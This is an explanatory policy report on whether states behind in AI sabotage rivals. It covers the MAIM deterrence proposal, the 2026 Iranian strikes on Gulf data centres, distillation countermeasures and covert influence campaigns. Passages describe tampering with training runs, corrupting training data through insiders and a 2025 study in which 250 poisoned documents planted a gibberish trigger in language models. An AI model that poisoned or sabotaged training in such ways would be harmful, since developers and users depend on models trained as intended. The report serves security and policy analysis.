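Anthropic has built programs that look for copying across large groups of accounts, and it shares what it finds with other AI companies and cloud providers. It also checks customers more carefully when they sign up as students, security researchers or start-ups, because copiers often used those routes. According to Lawfare, when a prompt to Fable 5 seemed related to distillation, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered instead.

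None of this stops a determined copier for long. According to Just Security, new accounts replaced the banned ones within hours. Companies can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this as harder to prevent than direct copying. A developer could refuse to sell access to its best model and offer it only inside its own products, but it would lose a large part of its business.

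The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers to make the copied data less valuable. Anthropic was already working on ways to make its answers less useful for distillation, though it said these should not make Claude worse for legitimate customers.

Altering a model's answers only for copiers may be difficult, because copiers are rare among millions of customers. Suppose one account in a thousand belongs to a copier, and a detector catches 90 percent of copiers but also flags 1 percent of honest customers. Out of 100,000 accounts, it would flag 90 copiers and 999 honest customers, so more than nine in ten of the altered answers might go to honest customers. A programmer or doctor who got one would have no way of knowing. The company could reduce the harm by altering answers only when several signs point to copying, but it would then miss more copiers.

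Altering answers is also a mild form of disruption, since it is meant to make a rival's model worse. The United States allegedly did something similar in the 1980s by letting the Soviet Union acquire faulty turbines and chips. But here the agencies have announced the method publicly, and a copier can avoid the altered answers by using its own data.

Chinese developers are also better placed to find the faults than Soviet engineers were. They can run a program to see whether it works and compare answers from several American models. The agencies say the companies already test the quality of what they collect in order to detect such countermeasures. Subtle changes to writing or advice would be harder to catch than a wrong number or a broken program, but coding was among the main abilities the companies were trying to copy.

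## The 2025 proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage

In March 2025 three prominent Americans proposed that the United States and China should stop each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Superintelligence is AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The three were Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which a superpower that launched a nuclear attack could expect a devastating one in return. The paper contains the best-known argument that a state losing the AI race will turn to sabotage.

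### Why a small lead might provoke an attack

Chinese developers are only some months behind American ones, a gap that doesn't threaten China's survival. Hendrycks and colleagues think a lead of that size could become dangerous if it came with what they call an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AI systems design their own successors with almost no human help. If that made progress ten times as fast, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the old pace. The leader might then invent weapons that nobody else could match, perhaps including a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces.

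The laggard couldn't hold the leader to a promise not to use such weapons, which is the commitment problem Fearon described. The laggard would also be in danger if the leader lost control of its AI. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect a laggard to act before the leader finishes.

The lagging state would probably spy on the project first, then secretly tamper with it, for instance by blackmailing an employee into corrupting the training data. If that failed, it could openly hack a data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at the centre, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that missiles would be necessary.

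Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that such attacks are hard to prevent. The largest data centres are too big and produce too much heat to be built underground easily, most companies have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A company that tried to fix all these weaknesses would fall behind its competitors. Because each side can sabotage the other's projects, Hendrycks and colleagues think that MAIM already describes the situation, whether or not anybody chose it.

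Others had suggested related threats before. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for an international ban on frontier AI development, enforced by airstrikes on data centres that violated it. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Baum and colleagues suggested almost the reverse in 2022, that rival AI powers could live in relative peace if each threatened to retaliate against attacks on its essential AI infrastructure.

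### What the argument needs

The threat of sabotage can deter a leader only if three conditions hold.

1. The laggard can see the leader's project well enough to know when it becomes dangerous.
2. The laggard can reach the project and do serious damage.
3. The laggard would rather strike, and accept the consequences, than let the leader win.

The third condition involves weighing two dangers against each other. Roughly, a strike makes sense for the laggard if

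p × s × L > w × W

where p is the chance that the leader will dominate the laggard if nobody interferes, s is the chance that a strike prevents this, and L is what the laggard would lose under domination. On the other side, w is the chance that the strike starts a major war and W is the loss from that war. Suppose a government thinks domination and war would be equally bad, puts the chance of domination at 50 percent and gives a strike a 40 percent chance of working. It should then strike if it puts the risk of war below 20 percent. If it thinks the chance of domination is only 10 percent, the limit falls to 4 percent.

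Hendrycks and colleagues recommend several measures to make the situation more stable. States should discuss which AI projects they would consider threatening, and should begin with mild attacks so that the other side has time to back down. States should also build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and should avoid suddenly fortifying them. Eventually, inspectors with AI tools could check what a data centre is being used for.

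Hendrycks and colleagues both predict that states will behave this way and recommend it, but as Wildeford and Delaney pointed out the following month in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, it isn't always clear which they are doing. Only the prediction is relevant to whether states that fall behind turn to sabotage, and it could be right even if the recommendation is bad.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

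Mutual assured destruction works through retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple formula for this. A nuclear first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

where π is the chance that the strike destroys the rival's weapons before it can use them, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of attacking. With a cost of 10 and damage of 100, the prize has to be worth more than 120 if the strike has an even chance of success. If the chance is 10 percent, the prize has to be worth more than 1,000. A state that can reliably hit back is therefore fairly safe.

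The paper's model assumes that a state that achieved AGI and kept control of it would dominate its rivals so completely that they could not retaliate. If so, a rival has to strike before the leader achieves AGI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference from nuclear deterrence, and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. In his view, nuclear peace rested on neither side being able to gain from striking first, whereas MAIM relies on a constant threat to strike first. The objection is serious because a state that has to strike early has less time to find out whether it is mistaken. But a mistaken cyberattack on a training run would do far less harm than a mistaken nuclear strike.

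### Can a rival see what is happening?

A state that is behind may be unable to tell how advanced the leader's project is. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that the things spies can count most easily, such as chips and data centres, are poor measures of progress. A better algorithm might matter more and be much harder to notice. The work is also spread across many companies and sites, and a breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can report it. So a government might attack a rival that had bought chips for an ordinary cloud service, or miss a real breakthrough.

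DeepSeek's R1 is Arnold's main example. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said the model had surprised them. R1 could also have caused a false alarm if anyone had taken it as a sign that China was about to pull ahead, because the gap between American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's index widened again later in 2025.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would help. The first point is fair, but a policy of attacking dangerous projects makes mistakes about them more harmful. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis points out that relying on inspections is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to demand inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections a state may not know when to carry out the threat. It could threaten other targets instead,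 but Abecassis likens that to blackmail and expects states to resist it.

A state that spies on a rival's progress can also steal the rival's secrets, as Arnold notes. The target can't easily tell whether a spy is there to watch, to copy or to prepare an attack.

### Where is the line?

A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in steps that may each seem too small to fight over. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem". If the United States approaches superintelligence gradually, China may never have a clear reason to strike.

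Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as a line that states should not cross. Abecassis thinks this leaves too little time to respond, because such research might produce a decisive advantage very quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years. The line is also blurry, because AI takes over the research gradually. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering, and that this may be an early stage of an intelligence explosion. No state is publicly known to have treated the role of these agents as a reason for sabotage.

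Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a vague threat can be enough to deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't specified the threshold, and no rival seems willing to test it. The comparison is limited, because a country knows at once when its power grid fails, while China would have to recognise a change inside an American company.

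In RAND's first response to MAIM, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr argued that a threatened state might as well continue its superintelligence project, because giving in means losing the project, while defying the threat means losing it only if the attack comes and succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can apply to the riskiest methods, such as fully automated research, so that developers can avoid an attack by choosing safer ones. That answer depends on solving the visibility problem, because both sides must be able to tell which methods a developer is using.

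### Hiding, dispersing and repairing

Even a rival that knows when to strike may be unable to do much damage. Wildeford and Delaney think developers could spread training across many sites or move it underground, and could rebuild what they lost. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this would take a lot of time and money, and that slowing the leader is useful even if the leader never stops.

Cyberattacks may cause only short delays. Abecassis points out that developers watch training runs closely and keep saved copies, so they can go back to the last good one. Malware that destroys hardware would also have to work on many kinds of chips under different owners, who could switch off the power. Even Stuxnet, which attacked a single plant, probably affected only about a tenth of its centrifuges. A hidden fault in a model could last longer. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests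 that China might insert malicious code into American training runs, or merely claim to have, and that the United States might then not trust its own AI with military work.

Delaying the leader helps a close competitor most. If China is four to nine months behind, sabotage that set American developers back by six months would remove most or all of their lead, provided China's own work continued undisturbed. Russia would still be far behind.

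Delaney nevertheless suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it can't otherwise compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly write that states with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of sabotaging a rival's project or stealing its models. Russia does have fewer alternatives than China, but unless its attacks led to an agreement, it would have to keep attacking both China and the United States indefinitely.

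### The risk of war

An attack on American AI could lead to nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear policy, which left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore decide that an attack was riskier than the possibility of American domination.

Missile strikes would be even more dangerous. Nearly all the Chinese missiles that can reach the American mainland are designed for nuclear warheads, and American commanders might respond before knowing what the missiles carried. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Disabling the leading country's frontier training might take fewer strikes, because it still depends on a few very large sites, but even those strikes would hit the homeland of a nuclear power.

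Defenders of MAIM reply that a laggard would begin with small attacks, not missiles, and that these would show it was serious. This reply fits poorly with another of their arguments. Wildeford and Delaney had objected that victims of cyberattacks often can't tell who is responsible, and Hendrycks and Khoja answered that the risk of sabotage deters whether or not anyone can trace it. But an attack works as a warning only if the victim knows who carried it out. To make clear demands, the laggard would have to admit its part, which would invite retaliation.

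In its first response, RAND warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other with near-paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja think a secretive race between heavily defended projects would be worse.

### Alternatives built on resilience

Several researchers have since proposed alternatives to MAIM that rely on making attacks pointless. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also spy on Chinese progress, keep investing in AI, and disperse and defend its data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient American AI industry and defences against new weapons that rivals develop with AI.

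These plans might reassure a country that feared sabotage but do less for one that feared the other side's success. Under Mazarr's plan, each country would also hide parts of its own AI industry while trying to learn as much as possible about the other's. Mazarr thinks the danger is manageable because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single advance giving one country control over the others. Chinese models have stayed within 14 months of the American frontier since 2023, which gives his view some support, but people still directed the research during that period.

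The leader could also try to make its success less frightening. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might convince other governments that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. One idea is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow. Delaney doubts that any promise would bind a country once it had overwhelming power, and adds that the United States may not want to limit its own options.

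MAIM and resilience lead to opposite advice on security. Delaney notes that those who favour MAIM might want American companies to stay below RAND's highest security level, so that China can see what they are doing and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. That would also make the companies' models easier for criminals and other states to steal.

### Models and games of sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by sabotaging the other, although both would do better if neither did. Suppose each country gets a payoff of 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other country does, each gets a higher payoff by sabotaging it, so both choose sabotage and get 1 each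 instead of 3.

The result depends on the payoffs. If the payoff for sabotaging a peaceful rival were only 2, because the attacker lost trade or faced sanctions, each country would prefer to leave the other alone as long as it expected the same in return. Root finds that AI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes each make the situation less stable. The effect of repetition is surprising, since repeated games often make cooperation easier by letting players punish cheating. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's model when the players also face growing shared risks, such as AI that escapes human control.

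In Root's game, both countries have the same reason to sabotage, so it doesn't show that being behind drives them to it. Tabletop exercises come closer to testing this, because the players can see who is ahead. In one such exercise, Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology companies. Governments that see themselves as falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The game's developers have become more worried about this over time.

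Abecassis reports that in similar exercises, including one based on the AI 2027 scenario, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other in secret. Both kept making progress, but more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which spying, hacking or even missile strikes halted AI development, but cautions that the sample is small.

These games show which options occur to informed people under pressure, but players risk nothing by starting a war. The designers or referees also decide how much damage an attack does, so the finding that sabotage only slows AI may partly reflect their assumptions. Both teams used sabotage in the exercises Abecassis describes, which suggests that states ahead in AI may use it as readily as those behind.

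### What governments and Chinese experts think

No government is publicly known to have adopted MAIM. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) called the United States' lack of a national AI deterrence strategy a significant gap. It recommended threatening sanctions and diplomatic consequences against states that steal model weights or attack American AI infrastructure. Those threats would protect American projects from the kind of attack MAIM relies on.

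President Trump's public statements also suggest that the United States would not accept mutual vulnerability. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his insistence that the country will stay ahead. A government that expects to win has little reason to leave its own projects open to sabotage. But American spies and military hackers may well have prepared attacks on Chinese data centres, since preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, part of their ordinary work.

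China's view matters more for the prediction, because China is the most capable of the states that are behind. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts do not think their country will soon be at a severe strategic disadvantage. They regard the race as gradual and think using AI across the economy matters as much as having the best model. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not yet seem intent on racing to build it.

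All three accounts are second-hand and come from Western researchers, and officials planning sabotage would be unlikely to announce it. If the accounts are right, China does not currently hold the belief that the argument for MAIM depends on. Its estimate of p in the formula above would be small, and even a modest risk of war would outweigh the benefit of a strike.

That belief could change quickly. RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* finds that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the first country to keep its lead. American companies and politicians who describe AI as a race for permanent dominance may therefore give China a reason to sabotage American AI projects.

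### Would a laggard really attack?

Delaney has estimated probabilities for the argument, with China as the state that is behind. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If both were true, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down to avoid a world war.

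0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

The first two numbers alone give a 42 percent chance of effective sabotage. All the numbers are one researcher's guesses, and small changes in them change the product a lot. If each were 50 percent, the chance that MAIM works would fall to about 13 percent, and if each were 80 percent, it would rise to about 51 percent.

The argument for MAIM shows that a lagging state might want to attack, but it doesn't show that the state would. A government that expects to be permanently overpowered has a convincing motive. But to act on it, the government would have to trust its intelligence, believe that sabotage would achieve more than a short delay, and accept some risk of nuclear war. It would also have to prefer sabotage to copying the leader's models or building its own, which are safer as long as they keep the gap small.

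The race to build the atomic bomb is a partial test of whether states that fall behind turn to sabotage. When only the United States had the bomb, which seemed decisive, the Soviet Union relied on theft and its own work rather than sabotage, as far as anyone knows. Other states considered bombing a rival's nuclear sites but did not.

Abecassis asked in 2025 why nobody had observed any sabotage of AI projects. Iran's strikes on Gulf data centres in 2026 took place during a war, so they don't show whether a state would attack just to avoid falling behind. Perhaps no trailing state yet believes that the leader is close to a decisive advantage, or perhaps some sabotage has been mistaken for ordinary technical failure. If a trailing state acts on the logic of MAIM, secret tampering is much more likely than missiles, because it carries less risk of war and the attacker can deny it. It would also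 be the hardest kind of attack for outsiders to detect.

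## Physical attacks on data centres in 2026

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their war on Iran, drones hit a data centre in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services, which rents out computers for everything from banking apps to AI. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, describes the attacks of that week as probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres. Iran is far behind in AI, but it was also the weaker side in a war, and states in that position tend to attack whatever they can reach, so the attacks may not have been a response to its lag in AI.

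### What Amazon confirmed and what Iran claimed

AWS groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into availability zones with separate sites and power supplies. The UAE region has three zones. According to the AWS status log, "objects" struck a site in one zone and started a fire, and the fire brigade cut the power. The next morning, local time, a second UAE zone and one in Bahrain lost power within minutes of each other. AWS then confirmed that drones had hit two of its UAE sites directly and that another drone had damaged a Bahrain site by landing nearby. AWS blamed the conflict but did not name Iran.

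The first strike is logged at about 4:30 a.m. US Pacific time, which is late afternoon in the Gulf. Several accounts say it came before dawn, probably because the Pacific time was misread as local time.

Amazon's estimate of the repair time grew from at least a day on 2 March to several months at the end of April. On 15 September it said it could not recover anything that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. Most customers had moved their work elsewhere by then, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026).

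Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed the March strikes and several later ones. Amazon has confirmed much less about these.

| Date in 2026 | What Iran claimed | What Amazon confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 March | Strikes on Amazon sites | Direct hits on two UAE sites, damage to one in Bahrain |
| Late March | | Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again |
| 1–2 April | Amazon's Bahrain data centre "destroyed", Oracle's in Dubai hit | Loss of a second Bahrain zone during April, which took the whole region offline |
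| 21 July | Cruise missiles destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site | Nothing |
| 24 July | The remaining Amazon building in Bahrain destroyed | Nothing |

The April claim has some support. Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle’s Dubai data center* reports that missiles set fire to the headquarters of Batelco, a Bahraini telecommunications company that houses AWS equipment.

The evidence for Iran's July claims is weaker. Fighting had resumed that month after President Trump declared the ceasefire over. Iran had already announced the destruction of Amazon's Bahrain data centre in April, and in July the Guard announced it again, claiming a cruise missile strike. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent evidence for the strike, and neither the American nor the Bahraini government confirmed it. Three days after the July announcement,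 the Guard said it had destroyed the remaining building, according to *В Иране заявили, что уничтожили здание дата-центра Amazon в Бахрейне* (2026), from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti.

A CNN article treats the July strike as fact and says satellite images show extensive damage (Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026)), but that damage could date from the spring. If the missiles did hit, the region had already been offline for three months, so the strike brought Iran publicity but took almost no computing power away from users.

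### Iran's stated reasons

Iran gave different explanations for its attacks. After the first strikes, the Fars news agency said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to find out what part data centres played in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities". In April, the Guard called its attacks a response to the killing of Iranians. It had warned that if assassinations continued, it would target "American intelligence companies" that specialise in information technology, according to Ynet's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*.

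In July, Iran said it was retaliating for an American strike on Darkhovin, a nuclear power plant under construction. The Jerusalem Post reported that the Guard also described the attack as part of an operation against radars and air defences. According to a post on Telegram, Amazon was a target because it served American military intelligence. These statements all concern the war, and none mentions a race in AI. However, they are poor evidence of what Iran's commanders wanted, because a government at war has reasons to present its targets as military ones.

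### Economic pain or military use?

*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, gives three possible motives for the strikes. Iran may have wanted to impose economic costs, to affect American and Israeli military computing, or to disrupt daily life. Iran could have had all three motives.

The economic motive fits Iran's other targets best. Iran also attacked refineries, oil exports and tourist sites in the Gulf. In late March the Guard said it had struck two factories in the UAE and Bahrain in response to attacks on Iranian industry (Tasnim News Agency, 2026). The Gulf states have spent heavily to attract American technology companies so that they depend less on oil. Damaging a few data centres makes the region look unsafe to investors. RUSI adds that American technology companies drive the US stock market, so an attack on them also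 puts pressure on President Trump.

Some evidence also supports the military explanation. Amazon is one of four companies sharing a $9 billion cloud contract with the American military. Several news organisations reported that American forces used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on AWS, to assess intelligence and identify targets during the strikes on Iran. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that the United States made the Gulf's data centres targets by using the same cloud for banking and for war. Responsible Statecraft belongs to the Quincy Institute, which advocates a less military American foreign policy, but the argument doesn't depend on that position.

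Nobody outside Amazon and the military knows which sites do military work. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites it attacked did. Iran first said that it attacked them to identify their role, which also suggests it didn't know. So Iran probably attacked Amazon because the company worked for the American military, without knowing whether the strikes would hurt any military operation. It isn't publicly known whether they did.

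### Did Iran want to slow American AI?

There is little evidence that falling behind in frontier AI motivated the attacks on AWS data centres in Bahrain and the UAE. AWS opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its UAE region in 2022, before the boom in generative AI, and both mainly served ordinary businesses and governments. More than a hundred AWS services failed in the UAE. One was Bedrock, through which customers use AI models, but the rest were mostly general tools such as storage and databases. American companies train most of their frontier models in the United States.

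The best evidence for an AI motive is Iran's threat in April to annihilate Stargate UAE, a planned $30 billion data centre for advanced AI in Abu Dhabi, backed by OpenAI, Nvidia and others. However, the threat came days after the Revolutionary Guard had declared 18 American companies legitimate targets, including the aircraft maker Boeing. Iran seems to have picked prominent American investments in general, and the strikes that Amazon confirmed hit its ordinary cloud sites.

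Iran would also gain little from slowing American AI, because it has no frontier developer that could use the extra time to catch up. It could still fear AI as a weapon, since AI had just been used against it, and want to destroy the computers that run it. But that would be a military motive, and Iran would have it even if its own AI were as good as America's.

The United States also hit one of Iran's data centres in response to the Iranian strikes, according to the CNN article. RUSI also mentions American and Israeli physical attacks and cyberattacks on Iran's digital infrastructure. Both the state that leads in AI and the state that is far behind targeted data centres in this war, so it is hard to attribute the attacks to Iran's position in the AI race.

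### The effect on the Gulf's AI plans

In May 2025 the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt data-centre complex in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI was to be the first tenant and eventually take 1 gigawatt. In September 2026 OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal (MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026)). OpenAI did not comment. The war is an obvious reason to wait, but a company can have other reasons to put off a commitment of that size.

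Insurance has become more expensive, and some insurers no longer want to cover certain risks. An insurance broker quoted in the CNN article says recent events have made some clients reconsider whether to build. Al-Monitor's *What does Amazon war damage mean for Gulf cloud expansion?* (2026) says the damage casts doubt on multibillion-dollar investments in the region.

Data centre operators have not abandoned the Gulf, which still has cheap energy and wealthy governments. Amazon says it is replacing the damaged equipment in the UAE and will give an update on Bahrain in early 2027. The Emirati government is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

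The strikes probably had almost no effect on American AI as a whole. Amazon alone plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure (Haranas 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Companies that avoid the Gulf can build elsewhere, though perhaps more slowly and at a higher price, because power and chips are scarce everywhere.

### How hard data centres are to defend and repair

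A data centre is a large warehouse full of expensive equipment, with much of its cooling and backup power outside. Fences and guards stop intruders but not drones. An attacker can shut down the computers without hitting them, by disabling enough of the cooling that they overheat. In Amazon's case, the water used to put out the fires caused some of the damage.

Cloud companies rely instead on having several sites. AWS designed its main storage service to survive the complete loss of one zone, and the service kept working after the first UAE strike. It began to fail when the second zone went down. Suppose each of three zones has a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail is

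3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

or about once in 3,400 years. That is a reasonable way to plan for fires and floods. It doesn't work for an enemy who attacks all the zones in the same week, because the failures are then no longer independent.

Customers with backups in another country could carry on from there. A company training a frontier model would find this harder, because even with a saved copy of the half-trained model, it would need tens of thousands of spare chips elsewhere to continue.

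By mid-September, the Gulf sites had been out of action for more than six months, about as long as American intelligence agencies think the 2025 bombing set back Iran's nuclear programme. This seems to support one of MAIM's assumptions, that a rival could do serious damage to a data centre. But the fighting probably caused part of the delay, since Amazon had little reason to install new equipment while missiles were landing nearby. The sites were also within easy reach of cheap Iranian drones, whereas the largest American training sites are thousands of kilometres from any hostile state. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, has suggested missile defences for data centres in the Middle East.

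### Has anyone secretly sabotaged AI work?

Secret sabotage in peacetime would be much better evidence that states attack because they are behind in frontier AI, but there seems to be no public case of a state sabotaging a frontier training run.

In the best-known case of deliberate interference with AI training, the Chinese company ByteDance, which owns TikTok, accused an intern of tampering with colleagues' training runs. It fired him in 2024 and later sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). Online rumours put the damage far higher, but ByteDance said they were exaggerated and that its commercial models were unaffected. Nothing suggests that a foreign government was involved, but the case shows that one insider can disrupt training.

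An outsider might be able to do something similar by tampering with the training data. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 doctored documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase. The number hardly depended on the model's size, though the largest model they tested was much smaller than a frontier model. A state could plant such documents on the open internet at very little cost. But making a model write nonsense on cue is very different from making it worse in general.

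Chip factories are another possible target. In August 2018 a computer virus stopped production at several TSMC plants in Taiwan for up to three days. TSMC found that it had accidentally introduced the virus on a new machine that nobody had scanned. A hostile state could presumably do more damage on purpose.

### Power and undersea cables

The evidence of state sabotage is stronger for power supplies, which AI shares with other users. In December 2025 hackers attacked about 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a large heating plant, damaging control equipment but not causing a blackout. Polish officials blamed Russia. Investigators linked the attack to Russian state hackers but disagreed about which group was responsible. Poland is one of Ukraine's main supporters, which is enough to explain the attack without AI as a motive.

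Non-state actors also attack power supplies. In September 2025 arsonists cut the power to about 50,000 customers in Berlin. An anonymous letter, apparently from anarchists, said the target was a technology park.

Damage to undersea cables is common, and it is often unclear whether anybody intended it:

- **Baltic Sea, November 2024.** Two data cables broke as the Chinese ship *Yi Peng 3* passed over them. Swedish investigators could not establish whether the crew had dragged the anchor on purpose.
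- **Gulf of Finland, December 2024.** The tanker *Eagle S*, which was carrying Russian oil, damaged a power cable and several data cables with its anchor. A Finnish court dismissed the case against three of its officers because it lacked jurisdiction. Some Western intelligence officials thought the damage was accidental.
- **Taiwan, February 2025.** A ship with a Chinese crew cut a cable to Taiwan's Penghu islands. A Taiwanese court sentenced the captain to three years in prison for doing it deliberately, but nobody has proved that he had orders from Beijing.
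- **Red Sea, September 2025.** Several cables broke, which slowed Microsoft's cloud service. A passing ship's anchor was the most likely cause.

Seventeen cables through the Red Sea carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. Cutting many of them at once would be very disruptive, but it would be a poor way to slow AI development, because a training run moves most of its data between chips within one site and can continue while customers abroad have a slow connection.

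Russia is far behind in AI and has shown that it is willing to carry out sabotage in countries with which it is not openly at war. For example, Western officials blame its military intelligence service for parcels that caught fire at DHL depots in Germany and Britain in July 2024. Its known targets in Europe have mostly had some connection with the war in Ukraine. This suggests that falling behind in AI is not enough to make a state sabotage its rivals' AI projects, because if it were, Russia would be one of the likeliest to do so.

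## Covert campaigns against American AI and data centres

A state can also slow a rival's AI by encouraging the rival's own citizens to block it. This is cheaper than sabotage and carries little risk of war. American data centres are an obvious target because they need permits from governments that answer to voters. People apparently working for Chinese government clients have tried to stir up opposition to the data centres. The known Chinese posts reached almost nobody, and opposition kept growing after they stopped, although some American politicians and investors think such efforts explain much of the backlash.

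### The neutron bomb and a rare-earth plant

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union campaigned against the neutron bomb, a small nuclear weapon that kills mainly by radiation. The United States wanted to be able to use it against Soviet tanks in West Germany with less blast damage to nearby towns. After the Washington Post revealed the plan in June 1977, Soviet newspapers attacked the bomb as a weapon that killed people and spared property. Moscow also secretly directed peace groups that organised protests in Western Europe. President Carter postponed production in April 1978. A senior Hungarian communist later called the campaign one of the most successful since the Second World War.

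It isn't clear how much the campaign influenced Carter. Many Europeans disliked the neutron weapon anyway, Carter had moral doubts about it, and West Germany would accept it only if another country on the continent did too. The Soviet Union was behind in neutron weapons but ahead in tanks in Europe, so it was partly protecting a lead.

In 2022 China was clearly protecting a lead, since it already refined most of the world's rare earths. A network of fake accounts, known to researchers as Dragonbridge or Spamouflage, attacked the Australian company Lynas over its plan to process rare earths in Texas. The accounts posed as Texans and warned of radioactive contamination, cancer and birth defects. They later attacked a Canadian and an American company that had announced similar projects. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), two groups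 of outside researchers concluded the aim was to harm China's competitors. One of them, the security company Mandiant, found that the posts got little engagement. By 2025 Lynas doubted it would ever build the plant, but the obstacles were a waste-water permit and money.

The Lynas case counts against the simple theory that states use covert persuasion because they are behind.

### What OpenAI found in June 2026

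OpenAI's main findings are about two groups of ChatGPT accounts that it banned. The users in both groups wrote prompts in Chinese. They hid their location because OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China.

OpenAI named the first group "Data Center Bandwagon". Its members posed as Americans and wrote short comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. They also asked ChatGPT for comic strips about capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power stations to be available when demand peaks. Fake accounts on X posted the results with links to real news stories.

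The complaint had a factual basis. The price in the auction for 2027–28 run by PJM, the largest American grid operator, reached the cap of $333.44 per megawatt per day. For a household that needs 3 kilowatts at peak times, that comes to about a dollar a day (0.003 megawatts × $333.44).

OpenAI thinks the operators worked at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The same people tried to harass Chinese dissidents abroad and used ChatGPT to polish reports on their own work. The link to the state is closer than in the distillation cases, because governments apparently paid the company. But OpenAI doesn't show that any government asked for posts about data centres, and a contractor that has to show its clients results might pick a popular topic on its own.

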